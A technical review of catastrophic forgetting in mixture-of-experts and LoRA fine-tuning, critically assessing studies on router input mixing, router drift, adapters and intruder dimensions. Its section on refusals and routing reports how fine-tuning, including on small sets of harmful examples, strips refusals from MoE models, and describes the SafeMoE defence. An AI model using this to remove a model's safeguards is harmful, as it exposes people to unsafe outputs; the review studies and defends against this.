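Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, argue that most forgetting in MoE models instead starts in the attention layers. The heads of an attention block gather different kinds of information, which the block then combines into one vector. The router must choose experts using that vector as a whole. If it cannot respond to the separate properties of a text, it will send dissimilar inputs to the same expert, and training on one will disturb how that expert handles the others.

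To find out what information the router receives, they trained linear probes on its input $h$ while keeping the model frozen. Each probe is a simple classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, trained to predict one property of the text. They used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on Chinese social-media posts and statements from the US central bank. Throughout the model, the probes predicted four properties well above chance: the domain of the text, the stance it expresses, how common the token is, and its position. The probes relied on largely separate directions within the vector, so the properties are in principle separable. But the router computes only one set of scores. With just two experts, for example, a router that separates the two domains has to send favourable and critical posts to the same expert.

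Chen and colleagues then divided the router's input into equal slices, replaced one slice at a time with its average value, and measured how much each probe's accuracy fell. Each property depended mainly on a few slices, and different properties depended on different ones. Chen and colleagues treat each slice as the product of one attention head. But in a standard transformer, the output matrix mixes the heads and the layer then adds the vector from earlier layers, so a slice of the router's input is not the output of a single head. The probes show that the router's input is mixed, but they are weaker evidence that multi-head attention mixes it.

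Mixing matters only if different inputs need different updates. To check this, the researchers grouped tokens by the combination of the four properties, such as rare tokens near the end of critical posts about a given topic, and averaged the gradient directions in each group. Gradients from two random halves of the same group were closely aligned, while those from different groups mostly had a cosine similarity near zero, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

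When two gradients have a similarity near zero, a small step along one barely changes the loss for the other. If $g_c$ is the gradient for combination $c$, a small step of length $\eta$ against a unit direction $\hat{u}$ changes the loss on that combination by roughly $-\eta\, g_c \cdot \hat{u}$, which is about zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Damage therefore has to come from combinations whose gradients point in opposing directions, or from the curvature of the loss, which the approximation leaves out and whose effects can add up over many steps.

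### The effective composition number

To measure how mixed the traffic to an expert is, Chen and colleagues define an effective composition number. If $p(c \mid r)$ is the share of old-task tokens on route $r$ that have combination $c$, then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(r) = \frac{1}{\sum_c p(c \mid r)^2}.$$

With one expert per token, a route is the choice of that expert. Suppose an expert receives three combinations of properties in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares of the shares add up to 0.38, so $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The expert's traffic is about as varied as if it came equally from 2.6 combinations. A single combination would give 1, and three equal ones would give 3. Splitting a combination more finely can only raise the number, so results are comparable only when researchers count the same properties.

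Two mathematical results connect $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ to forgetting. The first, a mass bound, limits how much of an expert's traffic a few combinations can account for. For any $m$ combinations, at least a fraction $1 - \sqrt{m/N_{\mathrm{eff}}}$ of the old tokens on the route lies outside them. In the example, the bound is 38% for any one combination, and the actual figure for the largest is 50%. If $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ were 16, at least half of the old tokens would lie outside any four combinations.

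The theorem then considers a single training step that spares at most $m$ combinations. It assumes that the loss on every other combination rises by at least $\kappa$ with probability at least $\rho$. It also assumes that the loss is smooth and its gradients bounded, so that one step can change it by no more than some amount $B$ in either direction. The expected rise in old-task loss on the route is then supposed to be at least

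$$\Big(1 - \sqrt{m/N_{\mathrm{eff}}}\Big)\big(\rho\kappa - (1-\rho)B\big),$$

or zero times the second bracket if $m$ exceeds $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$. In words, the more varied an expert's old traffic, the less of it can escape a harmful update. Since $\kappa$ cannot be larger than $B$, the second bracket is positive only if $\rho$ is above one half. The theorem therefore takes for granted that an update usually harms the combinations it does not spare, which the near-zero similarities do not establish.

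The proof also has a gap, because it leaves the spared combinations out of the total, which is valid only if their loss does not fall. The update suits those combinations, so their loss may well fall. If 90% of an expert's old tokens belong to one combination that improves, average loss can fall even while loss rises on all the others. Allowing for the largest possible improvement repairs the bound, which still rises with $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, but mixing must be much greater before the bound guarantees any forgetting. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.75 and $\kappa$ equals $B$, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ must exceed $9m$ instead of $m$.

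The experimental evidence for this link is correlational. Chen and colleagues pooled the routes from all layers, sorted them by $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ into groups that carried similar amounts of old-task text, and found that loss rose more on the more mixed routes. But an expert that receives many kinds of old text may also receive more of the new text, and so change more. The grouping controls for the amount of old text, but not for the amount of new text or for differences between layers.

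### Head-wise routing on TRACE

The proposed remedy, MH-MoE, cuts the router's input into slices and gives each slice its own router and small set of experts. Each expert receives only its slice but produces a full-sized output, and the layer adds the outputs together. With eight slices and a choice of one expert out of four for each, a layer has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible routes but only 32 experts. Routing for one slice can depend on a text's domain while routing for another depends on its stance.

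Chen and colleagues tested this on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes detecting stance, summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. They compared it with a single adapter trained on every task in turn; with LoRAMoE, which uses several low-rank experts and one ordinary router per layer; and with O-LoRA, which discourages overlap between the updates for successive tasks. As before, negative backward transfer means forgetting, although the paper's appendix prints the formula with the sign reversed.

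| Method | Backward transfer, 0.6B | Final average score, 0.6B | Backward transfer, 8B | Final average score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | −19.0 | 29.5 | −7.3 | 54.0 |
| LoRAMoE | −11.2 | 37.8 | −5.5 | 55.1 |
| O-LoRA | −8.1 | 43.4 | −5.4 | 56.7 |
| Head-wise routing | −4.5 | 46.7 | −5.1 | 56.9 |

On the smaller model, backward transfer is −4.5%, a large improvement over LoRAMoE's −11.2%. Some of that improvement comes from having more possible routes, since LoRAMoE had only four experts per layer and used one at a time. When the researchers gave LoRAMoE 26 experts with five active, which allows 65,780 combinations with a similar number of parameters, its backward transfer improved to −9.3%. The remaining 4.8-point difference is a better estimate of what routing by slices adds.

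Even that estimate depends heavily on one task. In the comparison with equal numbers of routes, head-wise routing finished at 67.3 on the central-bank statements and LoRAMoE at 40.5. This gap accounts for about nine tenths of the net difference in final scores over the eight tasks. Task order also matters. Head-wise routing did better than LoRAMoE in all three alternative orders, but in one its backward transfer was −9.6%, against −18.3% for LoRAMoE.

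On the 8-billion-parameter model, backward transfer improved only from −5.5% to −5.1%. The researchers report no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.4-point difference could be chance. The larger model may already separate inputs well enough with one router, or mixing may matter less to it. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the researchers measured $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ only on the smaller model. Head-wise routing left about 5 points of forgetting at both sizes, which must have other causes or come from mixing that the slices did not remove.

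A test that varied the number of slices adds to the doubt. Final scores were 53.1 with two slices, 52.6 with four, 54.5 with eight and 56.9 with sixteen. The sixteen-slice score matches the 8B result, so these runs probably used the larger model. If so, head-wise routing with eight slices or fewer scored below ordinary LoRAMoE's 55.1.

In the LoRAMoE baseline, Chen and colleagues froze all the original weights of two dense Qwen3 models, including attention and embeddings. They trained only the low-rank experts attached to the feed-forward blocks and the gates that choose among them. The 11.2% of forgetting in the small model therefore occurred without any update to the original shared weights. A mixed router input may not explain all of it. With four experts for eight tasks, some tasks had to share experts. The gates were also still learning, and *GRIP* (2026) points out that updates to experts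 in early layers can change routing in later layers even when the router is frozen.

The setting also differs from a model built with experts from the start. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight of 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations, far more than either design on TRACE. The router may not use these combinations to separate inputs, but having so many makes a shortage of routes a less likely cause of forgetting in that model.

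## Router drift: when the same input reaches different experts

Router drift occurs when further training makes the router select different experts for the same input, or weight their outputs differently. This can make an expert useless even if its own parameters don't change. Suppose one expert has learned to handle questions about medicine doses, and fine-tuning on legal text leaves it unchanged. If the router now selects other experts for those questions, the model will answer them using experts that never learned the task.

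Drift has two causes. The router's scores for a token vector $h$ are $W_r h$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W_r$ and the vector by $\Delta h$, the scores change by

$$(W_r + \Delta W_r)(h + \Delta h) - W_r h = \Delta W_r\, h + W_r\, \Delta h + \Delta W_r\, \Delta h.$$

The first term comes from training the router. Developers who join separately trained experts also face it if they train the router after merging. The second comes from training any earlier part of the model, such as attention or the experts in lower layers. The third requires both changes. Freezing the router removes the first and third terms but leaves the second. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares freezing the router with training all parameters.

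### Measuring drift

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the router's old probabilities $p$ and its new probabilities $q$ for the same input:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that a layer has three experts, and that fine-tuning changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The drift is

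$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.392 - 0.139 - 0.069 \approx 0.18 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

KL divergence does not directly show whether the selected experts have changed. If the layer in this example runs two experts per token, it can keep the same two while their shares change from 0.78 and 0.22 to 0.5 each. A change from (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) to (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) gives a drift of only 0.003 nats, but a layer that runs one expert per token would now run a different one. Researchers therefore often also report top-$k$ agreement, the fraction of selected experts that the old and new routing have in common.

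*PR2* (2026) uses both measures during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. The researchers compared the routing when Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base generated its answers with the routing later in training. With a standard algorithm, agreement fell clearly and KL divergence rose quickly. At the last step, the selected experts matched completely in 76.9% of cases. The comparison covers only the short time between generating an answer and learning from it, so it does not measure how far the router had moved from the original model.

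### Refusals and routing

Drift matters most for abilities that depend on a few experts, and refusal appears to be one of them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that MoE models rely heavily on a small number of experts to refuse requests, so they measured how far fine-tuning moves the routing of harmful requests. For each request, they computed the KL divergence of the router's probabilities at the last token, from the original chat model to the fine-tuned one.

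They first fine-tuned three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) on 5,500 ordinary instructions. Drift on harmful requests and the share of unsafe answers both rose during training, even though the data contained no deliberate attack. When they used 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, both rose much further. Across checkpoints, drift and unsafe answers correlated strongly in all three models. In OLMoE, the percentage of unsafe answers, which they call the harmfulness score, rose from 0 to 62.

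To counter the drift, Kim and colleagues proposed a method called SafeMoE. It adds a penalty on changes to the routing of harmful requests,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_h}\,\mathbb{E}_{l}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{r^{(l)}_{\mathrm{old}}(x)}{\tau}\right) \Big\|\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{r^{(l)}_{\mathrm{new}}(x)}{\tau}\right)\right),$$

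where $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a set of 100 harmful requests, $l$ runs over the layers, and $r$ stands for the router's scores. The temperature $\tau$ controls which experts count most. A value below 1 exaggerates the differences between scores, so the penalty concentrates on the experts that the original router ranked highest.

Computing this penalty at every step would be slow, so SafeMoE does it only at regular intervals. It first records the original model's routing for all 100 requests. It then fine-tunes on the user's data as normal, pausing by default once per pass over that data to take a few steps that reduce only the penalty. On OLMoE, this added 17 seconds to a run of about 13 and a half minutes.

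The following results are harmfulness scores. For the last four models, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples and nothing else.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries and harmful examples | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE | Database queries and harmful examples | 0 | 64 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries and harmful examples | 3 | 49 | 0 |
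| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries and harmful examples | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Harmful examples only | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful examples only | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Harmful examples only | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Harmful examples only | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The penalty cost little on the user's task. OLMoE scored 48.9 on summaries with it and 49.3 without.

In all of these runs, Kim and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices only. The experts and routers kept their original weights, and for OLMoE the adapters amounted to about 0.015% of the model's parameters. All the drift therefore came from the change in the router's input, the second term of the equation above. This matters for containment because a developer who froze every expert and router could still end up with a model that answers most harmful requests.

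### Whether drift causes the unsafe answers

The correlation between router drift and unsafe answers is weak evidence on its own that drift causes the harm. Both increase as training proceeds, and so would almost any other measure of how much the model has changed.

The penalty is a better test because it intervenes on routing, and the unsafe answers nearly disappear. But it also trains the model on harmful requests, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do in the same way. These requests come without answers, so the model never trains on a refusal. Still, because the routers are frozen, the old routing scores can return only if attention produces vectors closer to the old ones. Those vectors also go to the experts and to all later layers. The model might therefore refuse again because it once more represents the request as harmful, and the return to normal routing might be a by-product.

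SafeInstr, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues compared with SafeMoE, serves as a partial control. It adds safe examples to the fine-tuning data and lengthened training by roughly 2%, about as much as SafeMoE did. It lowered OLMoE's harmfulness score from 62 to 46 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's from 70 to 25, far less than the routing penalty did. So a little extra safety training doesn't account for the whole effect. The control is only partial because SafeInstr mixes its extra examples in with the rest, while SafeMoE devotes separate steps to its own.

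Kim and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's weights instead of adapters. The harmfulness score rose to 58, and the penalty reduced it to 2, even though training could now change the experts directly. They take this as a sign that routing matters more than changes to the experts, but the penalty could again work through attention. The result does show that the experts could still support refusals, at least after the penalty had adjusted the whole model.

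They found the largest drift in the upper layers of OLMoE. Applying the penalty to the upper half of the model worked about as well as applying it everywhere, while applying it only to the lower layers gave much weaker protection. These results fit their account, but they also fit the alternative, because restoring the routing in an upper layer requires training to correct the vectors produced by all the layers below.

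In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning without any harmful requests. They trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter MoE model, on 20,000 mathematics problems and tried four ways of holding the router near its original behaviour while still letting it learn. One was a KL penalty similar to SafeMoE's, but its target was the average routing over a whole question or answer. The four methods averaged between 27.2 and 28.3 points over nine benchmarks, compared with 20.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Their main method, which adds a bias towards the old routing during training, also raised the average on benchmarks outside mathematics from 15.7 to 19.5. Keeping the old routing can therefore improve performance even when the training data contains no harmful requests. However, these tests measured abilities and not refusals, and Lee and colleagues report that the advantage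 over ordinary fine-tuning depends on the model.

They also found that strictly enforcing the original routing did much worse than gently pulling the router toward it. The strict version made every token in a question use the experts that the original router preferred on average for that question. This is more restrictive than freezing the router, which still lets the choice of experts vary from token to token, so the poor result does not show that copying the old routing exactly would do harm.

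The SafeMoE experiments tested eight MoE models but no dense model trained on the same data, so they can't show whether routing makes refusals more fragile. Dense models have no routers and also lose their refusals, which is why most earlier defences were designed for them. To help settle the question, researchers could run a fine-tuned model with the original model's expert choices on harmful requests, without any more training, and see whether the refusals return. They could also apply a penalty to the hidden vectors of a dense model and compare the benefit. Drift seems likely to contribute to the harm, but its share is still unknown.

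### Continued pretraining

Experiments with much larger amounts of ordinary text are more reassuring about routers. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) examined whether routers make forgetting worse when developers continue a model's original training on new text. They trained five small models on 400 billion tokens of English web pages, then on 200 billion tokens of either computer code or German web pages. To limit forgetting, they mixed old English text into the new data, a method called replay. The old text made up 40% of the German training data and 30% of the code training data.

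One of the models was dense, with 570 million parameters. The other four were MoE models with about 500 million active parameters and 2 billion in total. Two of these had eight large experts and used one per token. The other two had 31 smaller experts and used three per token, plus one that was always active. For each design, Thérien and colleagues tested two ways of balancing the load. The first adds the usual balancing loss and a penalty on very large router scores. The second, Sinkhorn balancing, treats routing as an assignment problem and looks for an even division of the tokens.

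The table shows how much each model's English performance declined, measured by the rise in loss on web text and the drop in average accuracy across ten benchmarks. The accuracy columns are differences between the reported scores.

| Model | Rise in loss after German | Rise in loss after code | Accuracy points lost after German | Accuracy points lost after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.066 | 0.059 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
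| 8 experts, Sinkhorn | 0.039 | 0.046 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 experts, balancing loss | 0.042 | 0.050 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 31 experts, Sinkhorn | 0.037 | 0.044 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 31 experts, balancing loss | 0.037 | 0.046 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The MoE models forgot less than the dense model as measured by loss. Thérien and colleagues think this is probably because the MoE models had more total parameters, since the dense model matched them only in computation per token. All four MoE models lost more accuracy than the dense model, although they started and finished with higher accuracy. The differences are small and each model was trained once, so neither comparison is decisive. Together, the results suggest that a router need not make forgetting much worse, but they are weak evidence that separate experts prevent it.

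Replay had a far larger effect than architecture. In the model with 31 experts and a balancing loss, English loss rose by 0.037 after German training with replay, and by 1.055 without it. This means that the probability the model gives the correct next English token fell, on a geometric average, by about 4% with replay and 65% without it.

When Thérien and colleagues describe MoE models as surprisingly robust even without replay, their claim about routing mainly concerns balance, which they measured as the largest share of tokens that any one expert in a layer receives. When training on the German data began, routers trained with the balancing loss distributed tokens very unevenly but recovered within 500 steps, while Sinkhorn routers changed only slightly. Balance affects the speed and cost of running a model because an overloaded expert delays the rest.

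But balance doesn't measure whether a given input still reaches the same experts. If two experts exchanged all their tokens, each of those tokens would go to a different expert, but the balance would be unchanged. A router whose balance is robust can therefore still drift a great deal.

Thérien and colleagues also measured drift more directly by comparing routing decisions on 20 million tokens of held-out text before and after the new training. Without replay, the share of decisions that stayed the same was 10 to 15 percentage points lower in every layer than with 40% replay. Routing changed most in the earliest layers, and the model trained without replay had both the most routing change and the most forgetting. Thérien and colleagues suggest that large changes in early layers may be linked to forgetting. However, they compared only three trained versions of one model, and the experts and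 attention probably also changed more in the version without replay.

In OLMoE, by contrast, SafeMoE found the most drift in the upper layers. This may be because the two studies trained different weights. Thérien and colleagues trained every weight, including the embeddings and the routers of the first layers, while Kim and colleagues, in SafeMoE, trained only attention adapters, whose effects can build up as a token passes through the model.

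Later work suggests that even the balance among experts doesn't always recover so easily. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) continued pretraining OLMoE, which started well balanced but lost its balance when the training text changed. A balancing loss only partly corrected this, and giving it more weight worsened the model's predictions and benchmark scores. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that an abrupt change of data caused a spike in the balancing loss and changed which experts were used most. Introducing the new data gradually caused no comparable spike, and the busiest experts tended to stay busy.

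These results are compatible with the findings on refusals because the two situations differ. Thérien and colleagues tested base models, which had not learned to refuse anything. Their main runs kept a large amount of English in the training data, whereas the fine-tuning data in the SafeMoE experiments contained no safety examples unless the defence added them. An example that complies with a harmful request also directly contradicts a refusal, while German text doesn't contradict what a model knows about English. Finally, average loss over web text can stay almost the same while the model changes how it handles one rare kind of input. If that input depends on only a few experts, a small amount of drift could cause such a change.

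### Separating router drift from expert drift

*SAME* added several LoRA experts and a router to the feed-forward blocks of LLaVA, a dense model for images and text, and trained the model on eight tasks in turn. When tested after each task on examples from the first task, the router assigned them to experts in proportions that moved steadily further from the original ones. Experts can also change while the routing stays the same, which the paper calls expert drift.

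To test whether misrouting explained all the forgetting, they froze the experts after each task and retrained only the router on the first task's data. This did not restore the original accuracy, so the experts themselves had lost something the first task needed. Accuracy was especially low after the second and fifth tasks.

Some of what they lost was trivial, however. The first task's multiple-choice answers are capital letters, while the second task's answers are mostly lower-case. After the second task, 70.6% of the answers that were correct in substance were marked wrong only because the model had written "a" instead of "A". Scores recovered after the third task, which has capitalised labels, and fell again after the fifth. An expert can therefore appear to have lost knowledge when it has only learned a different answer format.

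*SAME* treats the two kinds of drift with separate remedies. For the router, it records which directions its input vectors have varied in so far and divides each proposed update $G$ into two parts:

$$\Delta W_r = G\,V_{\parallel} D\, V_{\parallel}^{\top} + G\,V_{\perp} V_{\perp}^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V_{\parallel}$ are the directions in which inputs have varied most, and those of $V_{\perp}$ are the rest. Old inputs have almost no component along $V_{\perp}$, so the second part hardly affects their routing. The first part does affect it, and the diagonal matrix $D$ is meant to limit this effect by scaling each direction. Each entry of $D$ is the direction's singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much the inputs vary along it, divided by the average of the singular values from the largest down to $\sigma_i$.

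If the singular values are 4, 2 and 1, for example, the factors are 1, 0.67 and 0.43. The update is not reduced in the direction where inputs vary most, even though a change there would affect old inputs most. Without $D$, the two parts would add up to the ordinary update. By these formulas, the method slows the router's learning in some directions instead of confining it to harmless ones. A lower learning rate for the router might achieve part of the same benefit.

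When updating the experts, the method takes smaller steps along directions that earlier inputs used heavily. It also temporarily freezes experts that mattered for earlier tasks but contribute little to the current one. As the remedies were added one at a time, average final accuracy rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 61.3% with the router remedy, 65.9% with the smaller expert steps, and 66.8% with the freezing. On these figures, about two thirds of the gain came from stabilising the router.

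That fraction is doubtful. The 50.6% baseline is identical on every task to results the researchers took from an earlier publication, so differences in set-up may account for some of the first jump. On a new sequence of ten tasks, where they ran every method themselves, the complete method scored 46.5% and the ordinary mixture of LoRA experts 44.5%, a gain of 2.1 points. On a third benchmark the gain was 15.1 points, so the benefit evidently varies a lot with the tasks. The researchers also did not test the expert remedies without the router remedy.

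Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PASs-MoE*, start from the same two problems but argue that they make each other worse. While the router learns to send old inputs elsewhere, the experts also change how they respond to those inputs, and nothing keeps the two changes consistent. Their solution is to remove the separate router. A LoRA expert first multiplies its input $h$ by a small matrix $A_e$, so the size of the result shows how strongly the expert responds. The method turns these responses directly into weights:

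$$s_e(h) = \frac{1}{r}\,\|A_e h\|^2, \qquad \pi(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(s_1(h), \ldots, s_E(h)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $E$ is the number of experts. If an expert changes, its weight in the mixture also changes. A second component then protects each expert by estimating which of its $r$ directions were important for earlier tasks and penalising changes to them.

Hou and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, again with LLaVA as the base model and with six experts. They ran the tasks in one order and in its reverse. Their backward transfer averages include the last task, which the model has had no chance to forget, so they are slightly closer to zero than averages from the usual formula.

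| Method | Final average score | Backward transfer | Backward transfer, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 28.2 | −22.1 | −24.0 |
| LoRA experts, selected few | 32.4 | −15.3 | −21.9 |
| LoRA experts, all active | 43.4 | −6.6 | −21.5 |
| All active, weights from the experts' responses | 46.3 | −4.2 | – |
| The same, with important directions protected | 48.5 | −2.2 | −2.7 |

Replacing the router and protecting the experts each reduced forgetting by a little over 2 points. When Hou and colleagues protected random directions instead of the important ones, backward transfer was −4.9, slightly worse than with no protection, so the choice of directions matters. These results don't cleanly separate the effects of router drift and expert drift, because protecting $A_e$ also stabilises the routing weights that the method computes from it.

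They also measured drift with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Their method showed less drift and higher accuracy on old tasks than the ordinary mixture. However, low drift alone does not show that experts have kept their specialities, because a mixture that always weighted every expert equally would have no drift.

Two baseline results bear on whether modular structure helps by itself. Selecting only a few experts per input, which is supposed to confine each update to those experts, led to more forgetting than running all of them. With all experts active, every expert receives a gradient from every input, so the better result can't come from leaving some experts untouched. When the tasks were in reverse order, ordinary mixtures forgot almost as much as a single adapter. All the runs used one random seed, but a difference of about 15 points between two orders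 of the same tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

The complete method did much better in the reversed order, but its average of −2.7 understates how much the model forgot. The model lost 17.7 points on the first task and 16.0 on the second, but a gain of 27.0 points on questions about art offset most of the total loss.

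## Adapters: what a small separate update protects and what it does not

An ordinary adapter has no router, so it cannot make the model lose an ability by sending an input to the wrong expert. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but the adapter acts on every token while it is attached.

Developers can no longer easily remove an adapter once they merge it, which means adding its correction to the original weights and storing only the sum. To undo the merge, they need a copy of either the original weights or the adapter, and subtracting the adapter may leave small rounding errors.

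A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only about 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix, but a small adapter can still have a large effect. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^\top$, so

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b.$$

Every token receives a multiple of the same vector $b$, and the multiple depends on how far the token's vector $x$ points along $a$. If $a^\top x$ is 2 for a typical token in the new data and 0.5 for a token in unrelated text, the unrelated token receives a quarter of the correction that the typical token receives. The training loss includes only the new examples, so it does not penalize this change to the unrelated token.

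### Forgetting with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

In the best-known comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, or LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Some runs used instruction tuning on questions and answers, and others continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens. The retention score is the average on three tests of common sense and school science, so a higher score means less forgetting.

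| Training | LoRA rank | Retention with LoRA | Retention with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 0.567 | 0.559 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

LoRA retained clearly more after training on code. In mathematics, rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning.

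LoRA often learned less too. After four passes over the code instructions, the rank-64 model solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount. On code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

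Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning until both methods reached the same accuracy. In every task, full fine-tuning worsened the model's predictions on its pretraining text more than LoRA did.

Later work suggests this advantage is less general. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned the most, but full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore compared many learning rates and intermediate checkpoints. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2-small, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Llama-2-7B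 showed the same overall pattern. When they kept only the rate at which each method learned the most, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' 2024 result.

They tested the 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning could do better, and tested code only on the much smaller GPT-2. LoRA's advantage on code at the larger size may therefore remain after a fuller search over learning rates.

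Liu and colleagues explain forgetting with an approximation that applies to any small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta.$$

$L_{\text{pre}}$ is the loss on pretraining text, $\theta_0$ is the weights after pretraining, and $H$ is the curvature of that loss. We assume pretraining ends near a minimum, so there is no first-order term. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. Forgetting therefore depends on the size and direction of the weight change, and the number of trained parameters matters only through its effect on these.

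Studies of safety training fit this account. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that in most layers LoRA changed the weights more than full training did, yet general performance fell only slightly. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), LoRA updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full updates did, which may be why they preserved reasoning better. The difference was sometimes small.

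*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that LoRA did not reduce forgetting compared with full fine-tuning when both learned the same amount. On four sets of questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 551 answers and forgot 705 with LoRA, and learned 549 and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning. These runs used plain gradient descent, which Liu and colleagues found to cause more forgetting than AdamW for the same amount of learning, so the result may not hold for ordinary training. But LoRA does not prevent forgetting under more usual conditions either. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA training on mathematics had reduced performance on earlier abilities by about 5.5 percentage points when learning peaked.

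### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for a difference in the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and produces an output along $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The researchers compared the strongest of these directions in the fine-tuned matrix with all those in the original. They call a fine-tuned singular vector $y_j$ an intruder dimension if

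$$\max_i\, \cos(y_j, u_i) < \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. An intruder is thus a strong direction that resembles no single direction in the original matrix. It can still be a mixture of them, since a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their ten strongest directions, while LoRA models commonly had them. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks as high as 256, but not at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. Low rank probably contributes to intruders, because a low-rank update must concentrate its effect in a few directions. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning changes the weights along far more directions, with ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA settings.

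To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update. Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. These results are good evidence that intruders cause some of the damage. Two thirds of the forgetting remained in that model, though the researchers weakened only one intruder per matrix and did not remove it completely.

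Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at large rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Test accuracy had no clear relationship with the number of intruders, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for the new task alone could miss the damage. Copying the rate from full fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times higher, according to *lora primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. Models trained with the scaling constant $\alpha$ fixed at 8 reached the same accuracy as those with $\alpha = 2r$ but forgot more.

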